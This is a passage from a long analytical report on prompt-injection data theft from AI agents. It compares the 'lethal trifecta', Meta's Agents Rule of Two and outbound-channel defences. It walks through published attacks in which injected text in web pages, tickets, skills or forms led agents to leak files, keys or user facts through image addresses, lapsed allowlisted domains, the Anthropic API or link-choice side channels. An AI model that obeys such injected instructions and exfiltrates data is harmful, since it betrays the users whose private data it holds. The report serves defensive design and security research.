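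If someone connected servers picked at random from the sample, the chance of having all three roles would be about 5 percent with five servers and about 21 percent with ten, based on the counts for each role and their overlaps. This estimate is rough because people choose servers that go together. Someone who wants help with office work, for example, is likely to connect mail, files and web search on the first day. The roles also cluster by the purpose of the server. Among servers for email and other communication, 37 percent had a tool that could send data out, and among those for software development and testing, 29 percent could read private data.

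The study's counts are probably too low. Around 30 percent of the servers needed an account with an outside service that the team found hard to get, for example because it required a company login or a credit card. Others needed a complicated set-up or didn't run. So a tool that failed the live test was not necessarily harmless. Services that require a company login also seem especially likely to hold private data.

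Counting servers also misses tools built into the client. One of the tools with all three roles runs any command on the user's computer, so it can fetch a web page, read a file and upload the file. Some clients include such a tool, so their users may have the trifecta before connecting any server.

The detailed figures contain some errors, but none changes the overall findings. The counts of servers with each combination of roles add up to 368 instead of 370. In the list of the ten servers with the largest number of risky tools, the Hacker News server has nine tools that send data out and none that bring it in, but the text cites it as an example of a server with many ingestion tools. If those nine are in the wrong column, the count of network access tools is about 5 percent too high.

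### Whether the pieces work together

A tool that can play a role in an attack may not do so when an injected instruction calls for it. Zhao and colleagues therefore built ten chains, each with one tool for each role. For nine chains, they combined tools from different servers at random, favouring popular servers. The tenth used tools from a single Microsoft 365 server. They put instructions where the first tool would read them, made an ordinary request in Cursor and checked whether the private data arrived. Cursor ran without asking for approval.

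Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once in ten trials, but only 36 of the 100 trials succeeded overall. The most reliable chain, which fetched a web page, read a local file and sent the file by Gmail, worked eight times. The one that never worked required the agent to copy a work plan into the name of a folder for a music collection. Zhao and colleagues concluded that attacks succeed more often when the tools plausibly belong together, which would make the combinations that users find most natural also the most dangerous.

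The choice of model made an even bigger difference. The team tried the Gmail chain with seven models, several clients and three wordings of the attack. DeepSeek R1 leaked the file in 45 of 60 trials and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 53 of 75, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never leaked it in 75 trials each. But the team didn't adapt the wordings to the models that resisted. In Gray Swan's competition, where people could keep rewriting their attacks, every model failed at least once.

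These tests also ran without a user who might have refused a suspicious tool call. A large minority of users run their agents this way too. Zhao and colleagues cite figures published by Anthropic in which about 20 percent of new users and more than 40 percent of experienced users let their agent run without any approvals.

### Demonstrations and thefts

Security companies produced all four 2025 leaks, and none of the four reports describes a victim. Invariant Labs used its own demonstration account, CodeIntegrity staged its attack, and Aim Labs knew of no affected customers. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral) calls the Copilot attack the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a product in general use, not that a criminal used it.

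The companies that found the leaks had something to gain from making them look serious. Invariant Labs and Aim Labs both used their reports to promote products that protect AI agents. That is a reason to be cautious about phrases such as "complete compromise", but not to doubt that the leaks were possible, since Microsoft patched Copilot and Supabase conceded the main point while objecting to how General Analysis had published it.

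The makers' assurances differ in strength. Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak had affected no customers, according to Ravia. Microsoft operates Copilot itself, so it presumably had records to check. Supabase said in September 2025 that it knew of no reported leak through its MCP server. At the time, developers ran that server themselves or through another company, so Supabase would have depended largely on its customers to notice and report a theft.

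Such a leak might be hard to notice. Invariant Labs' attack left a public pull request that the owner could find. In EchoLeak, the only outward sign was an image request from the employee's browser, and Copilot didn't mention the email that had caused it. A company could lose data this way and never connect the loss to its assistant.

Outsiders have misused real AI products without stealing anything. In January 2024 the delivery company DPD switched off its customer service chatbot after customers discovered that they could make it swear, which embarrassed the company but revealed nothing private. In September 2025, when *The Economist* used this example, Willison told the magazine that "we've not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of this", and worried that people might not take the risk seriously until such a theft happened. He later predicted that in 2026 coding agents would have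 a disaster equivalent to the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In August 2026 he was still describing this as a prediction and hoping to be wrong.

The absence of victims in the Copilot case is weak evidence of what criminals would do, because the public learned of the attack only after Microsoft had fixed the flaw. The Supabase case is better evidence because General Analysis published its method while developers were still running the server with full access to live databases. About ten weeks later, Supabase had heard of no customer who had lost data. Either criminals were slow to use the published attack, or some used it and nobody noticed.

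## Meta's Agents Rule of Two

The lethal trifecta covers only data theft. Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published on 31 October 2025, also covers other damage, such as an agent wiping a customer database or paying a false invoice. Meta took the rule's form and much of its name from the developers of the Chrome web browser.

### The browser rule behind the name

Chromium is the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome. According to its document *The Rule Of 2*, code that handles data from the internet should combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. In *Chromium Docs*, Willison (2025) dates the rule to 2019. He wrote about it in August 2025, before Meta's post, because Alex Russell told him it resembled the trifecta.

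An input is untrustworthy if nobody has verified its source, or if its format is so complicated that the code reading it probably contains mistakes. In an unsafe language, such as C or C++, a mistake can make the program overwrite memory it should never touch. Code has high privilege if it can do whatever the user can do, with all of the user's data and accounts.

Suppose a browser decodes images with a highly privileged program written in C++. An attacker puts a malformed image on a web page. The image triggers a memory bug, and the attacker gains control of the program and everything it can reach. Chromium's programmers can prevent this in three ways. They can rewrite the decoder in Rust, a memory-safe language, which removes nearly all bugs of this kind. They can run it in a sandbox, an isolated process with few privileges, so that an attacker who takes it over gains little. Or they can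 accept only images with cryptographic proof of coming from a trusted company, such as Google.

The rule suits Chromium because memory corruption causes most of its worst bugs. As of March 2019, only about 5 of its 130 public critical bugs were not obviously due to memory corruption. Chrome's security team generally won't approve new code with all three properties, though some older code still breaks the rule.

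Chromium's programmers assume that code reading hostile input will have a bug, and they limit the damage the bug can do. Meta applies much of this reasoning to agents. It assumes that an agent reading hostile input will be vulnerable to prompt injection, and it limits the damage an injection can do. A reviewer can apply either rule without finding the flaw first. For an agent, the reviewer can count its properties without knowing which wording would fool the model.

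But language models have no equivalent of Rust. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* describes these models as layers of mathematics that mix trustworthy and untrustworthy inputs. An agent's developer is therefore like a programmer who has to use C++. According to a slide in LeadDev's *What Your Browser Can Teach You…* (2024), the unsafe language is "a given" in a browser, so programmers must keep untrustworthy inputs away from high privilege.

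Applied strictly to agents, Chromium's rule would forbid any agent that reads strangers' text from having high privilege. Meta's rule is looser because it divides privilege into access to sensitive systems or data and the ability to act, and it allows such an agent to have either one but not both.

Another of Chromium's methods is to convert a risky file to a simpler format inside a sandbox before privileged code handles it. This works less well for agents. Converting an image to plain pixels should destroy anything malformed in it, but a summary of a hostile email is still text and may still contain the attacker's instruction. Reducing the email to one of five fixed categories would work much better, but it would lose most of the content.

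### What Meta's rule requires

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is meant to apply "until robustness research allows us to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection". Until then, an agent must have no more than two of three properties within a session:

- **[A]** The agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **[B]** The agent can have access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **[C]** The agent can change state or communicate externally.

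A state change is a lasting alteration to a system, such as a deleted file or a payment. All three definitions cover what an agent can do, whether or not it does it. An agent with a tool for sending email has [C] even when it sends nothing, because an injected instruction could make it use the tool.

Each property is either present or absent, so there are eight possible combinations, and the rule restricts only the one with all three. If a task needs all three and the agent can't start a new session partway through, Meta requires supervision, either through human approval of the agent's actions or through "another reliable means of validation".

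Meta counts properties per session because a fresh context window contains no text from strangers. The same agent could therefore read email from strangers in one session and work on private files in the next.

This works only if the text doesn't carry over into a later session. Many agents keep notes between sessions, and a hostile email could make an agent write an instruction into its notes, which a later, more powerful session would read. In mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two*, a security researcher commenting on the post asks whether [C] covers changes to the agent's internal state. The researcher guesses that it doesn't, but thinks it will be crucial for agents with lasting memory. If [C] doesn't cover such notes, a developer should at least treat them as untrustworthy input when the next session opens them.

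### Where the rule is stricter than the trifecta

[A] is essentially Willison's untrusted content. The other two properties are broader than his, because [B] covers sensitive systems as well as private data, and [C] covers state changes as well as outbound channels. So every agent with the lethal trifecta also has all three of Meta's properties, but the reverse isn't always true.

If an agent reads text from strangers, four combinations of access and action break Meta's rule. The table gives an example of what an attacker could do with each.

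| The agent has access to | It can communicate externally | It can change state |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Send customers' records to the attacker | Delete or falsify the records |
| A sensitive system | Send fraudulent messages from the company's own account | Shut down a live server |

The trifecta covers only the theft of customers' records. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) called this the one problem with his idea and welcomed Meta's addition of state changes as a neat solution.

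An online shop might let anyone report a bug on a public page. An agent reads the reports and corrects faulty stock records in the shop's production database. It has no tool for sending messages or fetching web pages. The engineers see its log as plain text, and no outsider can read the tables it changes.

This agent passes Willison's test because it has no outbound channel, even if the database is full of private data. But it fails Meta's rule because public bug reports give it [A], the production database gives it [B], and the power to alter records gives it [C]. An attacker could file a report telling the agent to delete every stock record. No data would leak, but the shop would have to stop trading while its engineers restored a backup.

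The attacker might get data out as well. If the agent can also write to the table of user permissions, an injected instruction could turn the attacker's ordinary account into an administrator's. The attacker could then log in through the shop's website and read customers' records there. An engineer who checked only the agent's sending tools would miss this outbound channel.

The shop could comply with the rule by letting the agent read only reports written by staff, but the agent would then miss faults that only customers notice. It could give the agent a test database with invented records, and have an engineer repeat any useful correction on the live database. Or the agent could propose each change and wait for an engineer to run it. All three take more staff time, which is the main drawback of a stricter rule.

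### Email-Bot and its three cures

Meta's main example is a hypothetical assistant called Email-Bot, which reads new mail, looks through old mail and sends replies. It has all three properties. According to Meta, a hostile email might make it forward private messages to the attacker or send phishing messages (fraudulent mail meant to trick the recipient) to the user's friends.

Meta's first option is to remove [A] by having Email-Bot process mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. The user then gets no help with mail from strangers, which is probably where an assistant would save the most time. A trusted sender may also forward a stranger's message or lose control of their account. The mbgsec researcher thinks the big problem with the example is telling untrusted mail from private mail, since both arrive in the same inbox.

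Giving up [B] is the safest option but the least useful. Email-Bot would run in a test environment with no real mail, which might suit a developer training it but wouldn't help someone who needs to clear their inbox.

Without [C], Email-Bot may send new mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a human has checked the draft. Meta presents these as alternatives, but they don't protect against the same attacks. A list of trusted recipients would stop the bot from forwarding mail to the attacker, but it would naturally include the user's friends, so the bot could still send them phishing messages. Checking each draft could stop both attacks if the user reads the drafts carefully.

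### Three designs and what each gives up

Meta also describes three other hypothetical agents, each with a different pair of properties.

| Agent | Control on the remaining property | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant [AB] | A human confirms every action, and the agent opens only web addresses returned by trusted sources | Bookings without interruption, and pages whose addresses the agent would have to construct |
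| Research browser [AC] | The browser runs in a sandbox with no saved logins, and the agent gets little private information beyond the user's request | Research in the user's own accounts and subscriptions |
| Internal coder [BC] | A filter admits only data from trusted authors, and people review what it blocks by mistake | Help from outside bug reports and public web pages, and time spent waiting for reviews |

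The travel assistant searches the web for information about destinations and uses the customer's private details to make bookings. Meta labels it [AB], although it can still make a reservation or pay a deposit once the customer agrees. Meta's post thus treats human approval both as a way to remove [C] and as the condition for keeping all three properties. Either way, the protection depends on a person noticing a bad action. In the Hacker News discussion that frontpage reproduces, a commenter called ares623 objected that people with too much to check would approve everything, and that this amounts to giving the agent the third property "with extra steps".

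The limit on web addresses doesn't depend on the customer paying attention, because an agent that can't construct an address can't put the customer's passport number in one. The agent can still visit many useful pages, and the mbgsec researcher liked that Meta restricts what the tool will accept instead of removing the tool.

The research browser needs to fill in forms and visit any site it finds, so Meta restricts [B]. The agent runs without saved logins, so a hostile page can't make it open the user's bank account or mailbox. But it still has the user's request, which may reveal a lot if the user is researching treatments for an illness. Meta accepts this and recommends telling users how their data might be shared. It therefore counts [B] as absent even though some private data remains, whereas Willison counts even the conversation as private data an agent can leak.

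The internal coder writes and runs code across a company's systems, and its developers want it to work at scale with few human checks. Removing [C] would defeat its purpose, and so would removing [B], because solving real problems requires working on production systems. Meta instead filters everything that enters the context window by author, which it calls author-lineage. The mbgsec researcher expects this to be very difficult for code, because most programmers don't cryptographically sign their changes. Even a perfect record of authorship wouldn't guarantee that text is safe, because a trusted employee can paste a customer's message into an internal document and be recorded as its author.

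The [BC] design has the best chance of running unattended, but only where a company can verify the origin of nearly everything the agent reads. Few consumer products can do that. Several commenters on Hacker News argued that most of the value of agents comes from having all three properties and running in the background. Meta partly agrees. It expects the rule to fit some sought-after uses poorly, particularly background processes where human approval would be disruptive or ineffective, and it is researching whether other AI systems could supervise agents instead.

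An agent's properties may also change during a session. Meta allows some of these changes if they prevent an attack from completing the chain from [A] through [B] to [C].

### The dispute over [A] with [C]

Meta illustrated the rule with three overlapping circles. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes the original version, in which Meta labelled the overlap between any two circles "Safe" and the centre "Danger". This implied that an agent without [B] could safely read anything a stranger wrote and change things in response.

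Willison at first praised the rule without reservation, then added an objection to his post. An agent that reads untrustworthy text [A] and can change state [C] may cause harm even without private data or access to private systems, so he rejected the label "safe" for that combination. He saw no tidy fix, because an exception for one pair would undermine the simplicity that made the rule useful.

Mick Ayzenberg, a co-author of the Meta post, replied on Hacker News that [B] covers access to any sensitive system, not only private systems or data. An agent without [B] may write and communicate freely, except with "any systems that matter" for its user's security. His example was an agent in a tight sandbox, isolated from production systems. In another comment, he accepted the criticism of the word "safe", and Meta changed the label to "lower risk". He described the rule as a minimum bar for preventing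 the most serious effects of prompt injection.

Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection for the user's own systems. If [B] includes every system whose alteration could seriously hurt the user, then an agent without [B] can't seriously hurt the user by altering a system. This reading is needed because someone who took [B] to mean only private data might give the online shop's agent a production database with no personal records, classify the agent as [AC] and let it run unsupervised.

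But the broad reading makes the [AC] case true almost by definition. The developer still has to decide which systems matter before anything goes wrong, and the rule gives no procedure for that. The diagram doesn't help much. Its text for [B] lists private user data, company secrets, production settings, source code and "other sensitive data". A developer working from that list would think about what the agent can read before what it can break.

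Ayzenberg's example is also easier to defend than Meta's own [AC] design, because an agent in a tight sandbox can damage only the sandbox. Meta's research browser runs in a sandbox too, but it sends requests and submits forms to arbitrary websites. A hostile page might make it post spam or flood a small site with requests, which would harm other people without affecting the user's accounts. Ayzenberg's qualification that a system must matter "for its user" doesn't cover these victims.

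The reply shows that the rule is consistent, but Willison was right about the label. "Lower risk" fairly describes an [AC] agent whose developer has thought broadly about [B], though the developer still needs to check what the agent can change.

A commenter called ArcHound worried that company leaders would use a diagram marked "safe" as a reason to discard security practices that took years to develop, especially if doing so saved money. Meta warns against that use and describes the rule as a supplement to established principles such as least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. Meta also warns that a compliant design can fail, for instance because a user blindly confirms a warning, and recommends several layers of defence when any single layer is likely to fail. The rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes, its use for spam, or false information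 that an injection puts into its answers.

### Later versions of the rule

Meta hoped that developers would eventually build the rule into tools. The maker of a tool offered through MCP could declare the tool's Rule of Two configuration, so that developers would know whether an action would succeed, fail or require additional approval. This would help when users combine tools from several makers, though the client would have to trust or check each maker's declaration.

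By 2026 the rule had spread to companies' security advice. Databricks (2026), a company that sells software for storing and analysing data, extended its AI Security Framework to agents in March. The extension added 35 risks and 6 controls, for a total of 97 risks and 73 controls. When explaining the new version, Databricks cites both Meta and Willison and gives Meta's three properties as the conditions that make an agent dangerous. The framework is a catalogue of advice that no one is required to follow.

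Databricks lists Meta's three properties under the heading "The Lethal Trifecta". In separate advice on prompt injection, it tells customers that the lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two lead to the same conclusion, and that an agent should have only two of the three properties. But they lead to opposite conclusions about the shop's agent. Customers who use Databricks' list will apply the stricter test, while those who look up Willison's definition because of the heading will apply the weaker one.

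Small changes of wording can also narrow the rule. Ross McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, correctly describes it as a generalisation of the trifecta, but he shortens [C] to "changing state externally". An agent that deletes its own company's database has arguably changed nothing external, so a reader might approve an agent that breaks the rule as Meta worded it. He also shortens [B] to "accessing sensitive systems", which leaves the reader to infer that private data counts too.

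*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) turns the rule into a condition that software can check. Under this proposal, an agent begins each task with few permissions and asks for more as needed, and a separate program, the issuer, decides whether to grant them. The paper's example is a coding assistant connected to GitHub with a broad access token. It can use about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository its user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs just two read-only tools.

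Every permission carries labels: U for untrusted input, S for sensitive data and X for a channel that communicates externally or changes state. The issuer records the labels each session has acquired and refuses any request that would give the session all three. Labels are "sticky", so they stay on the record after the agent gives up the permission that brought them in. An agent that has read a private file still has the file's contents in its context window after losing access to the file. Sub-agents inherit the labels, and the agent can't clear its labels by requesting a new session, because the issuer creates a session only when the owner starts a task.

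The agent also pays for extra permissions from a limited budget, and the price rises as the session approaches the forbidden combination. If φ is the fraction of the three labels in the set, the issuer multiplies the price by

s = 1 / (1 − φ)

With one label, φ is 1/3 and the multiplier is 1.5. With two, the multiplier is 3. With all three, the formula would divide by zero, which is consistent with the agent not being able to acquire the third label. Meta's rule treats an agent with two properties the same as an agent with none, since it allows both, but this scheme gives an agent that can see the prices a reason to avoid acquiring a second property it doesn't need.

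Sticky labels make this version stricter than Meta's. In Meta's example, an agent does research on the internet, then loses the ability to communicate before it accesses internal systems. Parkinson and colleagues' issuer would refuse that switch because the set would already contain U and X when the agent requested S. The refusal is unnecessary if the outbound channel is closed, but the stricter rule means the issuer doesn't have to check the order of events.

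Their version is weaker on sensitive systems because S covers only sensitive data. An agent that reads public bug reports and can alter a production database without reading anything private has only U and X, so it stays within the limit. The organisation's security team, which sets the forbidden combinations, could also ban such changes outright, as Parkinson and colleagues suggest for deleting a repository, but it would have to anticipate them. The paper presents the scheme as a research agenda and leaves open how well it would work in practice, including whether a model would reliably take the prices into account.

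## Closing the outbound channel

Both rules leave the designer to choose which property an agent goes without. Willison usually chooses the outbound channel, and in June 2026 called it "by far the easiest leg to restrict" if the system is to stay useful. Keeping strangers' text away from the agent is harder. In August 2025 the security company Zenity Labs showed that a support ticket could make an agent in Cursor leak a secret key, and Cursor advised users to connect only MCP servers that read trusted content. Willison (2025) thought this advice would be difficult to follow, because attackers have so many ways to get text in front of a model.

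A block on outgoing data also works when the harmful instruction comes from the user. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) describes an exercise in which a phishing message persuaded an employee to give Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a plausible instruction to collect cloud passwords and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Training a model to distrust tool output doesn't help here, because the instruction comes from the user, but blocking the machine's connection to the outside address would keep the passwords from being sent there.

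### The ways out

The difficulty is that an agent usually has several outbound channels, and a control on one may do nothing about the next.

| Channel | What carries the data | How the attacker gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Web request | The address, or an uploaded file | From the site's logs, or the account that receives the file |
| Image that loads by itself | The image's address | From the logs, once an app displays the image |
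| Link | The link's address | From the logs, once the user clicks |
| Search query | An address typed as a query, if the tool opens it | From the logs |
| Posted reply | The text of a comment, ticket or code change | By reading the page |
| Database row | The contents of the row | Through an app that displays it |

A link can leak data even if nobody clicks it, because some messaging apps fetch the linked page to show a preview. An agent can also leak data by posting a reply or writing a database row in a system its user trusts, where the attacker can read it. The agent never contacts the attacker's server in these cases, so a filter on network destinations doesn't detect the leak.

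### What an allowlist checks

An allowlist permits a request only if the destination's domain name is on a fixed list. It doesn't check who owns the domain today or which of the domain's services will receive the data. Researchers have shown leaks through both gaps.

In September 2025 Sasi Levi and Noma Security published ForcedLeak, an attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building business agents. As Willison recounts it, the untrusted content came from a public web form that turns enquiries into sales leads. The private data was the email addresses of other leads, and the outbound channel was an image in the agent's answer. Salesforce had told browsers to load images only from approved domains, but one of those domains had expired, so the researchers registered it and received the data in their logs. Salesforce corrected the list, then added a mechanism that stops its agents from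 producing links to untrusted domains.

An allowlist can fail even when none of its domains has lapsed. In November 2025 the security company PromptArmor showed that a web page disguised as a programming guide could make Google's coding tool Antigravity collect code and cloud access keys and open an address containing them. Antigravity's browser tool had an allowlist, but Google's default list included a public service for testing web requests, where anyone can create an address and read whatever is sent to it. Deleting that entry would close this route, but whoever writes the list would still have to check whether strangers can receive data through any other entry.

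The third case is harder to prevent by removing domains from the allowed list, because the destination belonged to the agent's own maker. In October 2025, security researcher Johann Rehberger looked at the domains Claude could reach when it ran code under the default network setting, "Package managers only". Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* reports that the first domain on the list was Anthropic's API, which other programs use to access Claude and which accepts file uploads from any customer. An injection could supply the attacker's own account key, and Claude would then upload the user's data to the attacker's account.

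Rehberger reported this on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, then said five days later that this had been a mistake. The vulnerability was still unfixed when Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, in January 2026. Two days later, PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. The company had given Cowork a folder of confidential property records and a document with hidden instructions, and Cowork uploaded a loan estimate to the attacker's account without asking for approval. The demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but Opus 4.5 leaked customer records the same way in a second test.

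The allowlist had worked as written, since the file did go to Anthropic. Anthropic's fix checks the account as well as the domain. According to InfoQ, a proxy that relays the traffic now accepts only the token issued to that session, so a request with anyone else's key fails. Rehberger had suggested a similar fix in October, which was to let Claude's sandbox reach only the logged-in user's account. InfoQ concludes that allowing a domain grants access to every function reachable through it. Superhuman's approved Google domain, with its public forms, and the Teams service in EchoLeak are two more examples.

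A short list of allowed domains is therefore less safe than it seems. Pluto Security, a security vendor, lists a code-hosting site and two public package libraries among the other domains Cowork can reach on company plans. Outsiders can open accounts on all of these, and Rehberger thought it quite possible that other entries on the list he examined would allow similar attacks. Pluto Security also found that Cowork's web search bypasses its network filter. Antigravity's file rules had a similar weakness. They stopped the agent from opening files that the programmer had marked as excluded, but the agent got around them by running a command to read one.

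Anthropic's developer documentation page *Web fetch tool* warns that a Cyrillic letter can look identical to a Latin one. An administrator who pastes a lookalike domain into an allowlist has approved a stranger's site. Allowing a domain in Anthropic's filter also automatically allows its subdomains, which is convenient for a company's own site but risky for a hosting service that gives each customer a subdomain.

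### Images, and messages to oneself

An app can show the agent's answers as plain text or refuse to load outside images. Either measure closes the channel completely in that app, but the agent may be able to put the same image somewhere else.

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork can email its own user or message them in Teams, Microsoft's chat app, without approval, presumably because a message to oneself seems harmless. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published in May 2026, shows how an attacker can use such a message to steal files. The untrusted content was a skill, a file of instructions that the user had found online and added to the agent. It made Copilot Cowork send the user a Teams message with images whose addresses contained download links for the user's files. When the user opened the message, Teams requested the images, and those requests sent the links to the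 attacker. Anyone who has such a link can download the file without logging in.

The attack worked in all five trials, with five hostile lines in an 81-line file. It also worked when PromptArmor selected Claude Opus 4.7, the more advanced of the two models Copilot Cowork was using. Opus 4.7 leaked more files than the automatic setting did because it searched more thoroughly for recent documents.

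PromptArmor describes this as a risk in the design, not a specific bug, and reports no fix from Microsoft for the images. It suggests that administrators limit what each user can read, and block downloads from the company's file store so that the agent can't obtain the links. With downloads blocked, people can view the affected files only in a browser, and can't print them or open them in Word or Excel. Sending the agent's messages as plain text would restrict users much less and would close this route, but only Microsoft can make that change.

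### Read-only access

Read-only database access closes the channels that depend on writing to the database, such as the support ticket in Supabase's case. A read-only web tool, however, can still send data out. Such a tool is restricted to GET requests, which a browser normally uses to ask for a page, and can't make the POST requests normally used to submit forms. But the address in a GET request can carry data to whoever runs the site. The blogger dyb makes this point in *The Read-Only Lie* about the July 2026 leak from Claude, whose web tool could make only GET requests.

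### Fetching only addresses the agent did not compose

Most of these leaks need the model to write private data into a web address. Anthropic's web fetch tool, released to developers in September 2025, guards against this by refusing to open addresses that the model has made up. Before each request, ordinary code checks whether the address has already appeared in the conversation. Meta proposed a similar defense for its travel assistant. Unlike an allowlist, this check lets Claude visit sites that nobody approved in advance.

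The protection depends on where in the conversation an address may come from. Anthropic accepts addresses from the user's messages, the results of the developer's own tools, and earlier searches and fetches. Willison noticed at the launch that the first two sources offer less protection than they seem to, because developers often paste strangers' text into what the software treats as the user's message, and tool results may contain such text too. He still thought that the ban on invented addresses protected against the common attacks, and the ban worked when he tried the tool in the Claude app.

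Anthropic's *網頁擷取工具*, a later Chinese edition of the web fetch page that mentions Claude Opus 5.5, explains that a developer's tool may create another weakness by repeating text that Claude wrote. For instance, if Claude writes code that prints an address, a tool that runs the code will return that address, and the fetch tool will by default open it because it appeared in a tool result. This removes most of the protection for an agent with both tools. Developers can exclude such tools as sources of addresses, and it is safer to do so by listing the tools allowed as sources, because any tool added later then stays excluded.

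Anthropic also refuses addresses longer than 250 characters and addresses that seem to contain a password or key that neither the user nor the developer supplied. It sets no default limit on the number of fetches.

In July 2026, the researcher Ayush Paul extracted a user's details from the Claude app's notes on past conversations without breaking the rule about invented addresses. He built a website for an imaginary coffee shop, with pages of links that stood for letters. Instructions on the site led Claude to spell out facts about the user by following one link after another. Every address was on a page that Claude had already fetched, so the tool allowed them all, and Paul could read the facts from the order of the visits. The site showed these pages only to Claude, which made the trick harder for anyone else to notice. According to Tencent's *Why AI Agent’s Memory Becomes Attacker’s Data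 Goldmine* (2026), the user sees only a harmless summary of the site.

Anthropic paid no reward, saying it had already found the problem internally. Willison reports that Anthropic fixed it by stopping the app's tool from following links in pages the tool had fetched. As a result, Claude can no longer open a contents page and click through to a chapter unless a search finds the chapter or the user supplies its address.

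Anthropic's documentation had listed fetched pages as a permitted source since the launch, though Willison calls the gap a loophole. The developer version still includes them by default, but developers can switch them off. A developer who keeps the default and gives the agent private data is relying on the model to resist the kind of trick that worked on the app.

### How much a choice of links can carry

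Suppose an agent may visit any one of k addresses, and the attacker can tell which one it chose. A single visit then distinguishes k possibilities, so it carries log<sub>2</sub>(k) bits of information. With n visits, the attacker can learn up to

n × log<sub>2</sub>(k) bits

Paul's attack offered a choice of 26 letters. Tencent reproduced it on a local test server with a choice of 37 characters (letters, digits and the hyphen), because the target was the keys that programs use to log in to online services. The last column of the table gives the fewest visits needed to leak a random secret of 128 bits, a common size for a cryptographic key.

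| Addresses to choose from | Bits per visit | Visits for a 128-bit secret |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 128 |
| 26 | 4.70 | 28 |
| 37 | 5.21 | 25 |
| 1,369 | 10.42 | 13 |

These are minimums, and the model would reach them only by converting the secret into an efficient code. A model that spells out the secret as 32 hexadecimal digits needs 32 visits, which is still few for an agent with no limit on fetches.

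The last row is a page that lists every pair of the 37 characters, which halves the number of visits. Listing every three-character combination would be impractical because it would take 50,653 links. If the agent can instead compose addresses freely, with 200 characters to fill from the same set, one request carries about 1,042 bits, 200 times as much as a choice among 37 links. The rule against invented addresses therefore slows a leak greatly even where it doesn't stop it.

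Anthropic advises developers who worry about leaks to limit the number of fetches, restrict the tool to known safe domains or turn it off. If the limit is five fetches and Claude can choose among 37 links each time, there are about 69 million possible sequences, enough to leak about 26 bits. That is far too little for a cryptographic key, but it's enough to answer 26 yes-or-no questions about the user, such as whether they have a certain illness. An attacker can get one such answer from a single address if Claude fetches it only when the answer is yes.

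The fix in the Claude app still allows a small leak of this type. An attacker who owned three of the pages in a list of search results could learn up to two bits from which of them, if any, Claude opened. By comparison, the upload in Rehberger's attack could carry a 30-megabyte file, or 240 million bits. Sending that much by choosing among 37 links would take 46 million visits.

Counting bits says little about harm, though. The download links that left Copilot Cowork were short, and each gave away an entire file.

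### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

Anthropic's tool limits which addresses the agent can choose, whereas Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in ChatGPT, stops the attacker from seeing which ones it chose. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT in this mode browses only stored copies of web pages, and no live request leaves OpenAI's network. An injection could still make ChatGPT open a series of pages that spells out a secret, but the attacker's server would receive no requests, so the attacker would learn nothing through browsing.

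OpenAI introduced the mode in February 2026 for companies, schools and healthcare organisations, and in June began extending it to personal accounts, including free ones. OpenAI turned off features for which it couldn't give strong deterministic guarantees. The table follows OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*.

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored pages only, which may be missing or out of date |
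| Images | None from the web, and perhaps none in ordinary answers; uploading and generating images still work |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing space | No network access |
| Files for data analysis | Only those the user uploads |
| Connected apps on personal accounts | No live access or writing that conflicts with the protections |
| Memory, file uploads and shared conversations | Unchanged |
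| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Network access unchanged |

The last row matters to programmers because the setting doesn't cover Codex. They have to restrict Codex separately, for example with its own allowlist.

In centrally managed workplaces, administrators choose which apps and actions to permit, and the mode doesn't automatically disable every connected app. OpenAI advises administrators to ask who could see the result. It discourages any use of untrusted apps, and any writing through a trusted app if an attacker might see what the agent wrote. Writing that only trusted people can see is a medium risk. Reading through a trusted app is less likely to leak data itself, but can still give the agent private data that leaks through another channel. Asking who could see the result would catch the support ticket in Supabase's case, which a list of approved domains would miss. Administrators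 might still misjudge a case like Copilot Cowork's, where only the user could see the message but displaying it sent the data out.

OpenAI warns that with the mode on, data may still leak through permitted apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques. The mode also doesn't stop injections from affecting ChatGPT's answers. Personal users can turn it off for a single chat, so the protection depends on whether they accept the missing features.

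In February OpenAI said the mode was meant for a small group of users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most people didn't need it. Willison praised its deterministic limits, but inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker. OpenAI's other defences, including monitoring and protections against leaks through web addresses, remain on by default. But OpenAI would have little reason to offer the stricter mode if it thought these defences were enough for everyone.

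Giving up the outbound channel is therefore easier for some tasks than for others. A lawyer who asks ChatGPT about uploaded contracts loses little in Lockdown Mode, but someone who wants an agent to compare live prices and book a flight can't use that mode.

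## Withholding private data or untrusted content

An agent that compares live flight prices needs open web access and has to read pages that strangers wrote, so private data is the only thing its designer can withhold. An agent that repairs a company's servers needs access to private systems and the ability to change them, so its designer has to keep untrusted content away from it.

### Running an agent where there is little to steal

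The strictest way to withhold private data is to run the agent in an isolated environment, such as a browser or virtual machine with no saved logins and no personal files. Meta's research browser works this way. The agent can compare flights, summarise public research or try out an open-source program, but it can't pay a bill, find an old message or read a newspaper the user subscribes to. The user also has to book any flight it finds, because booking takes a passport number and a payment card.

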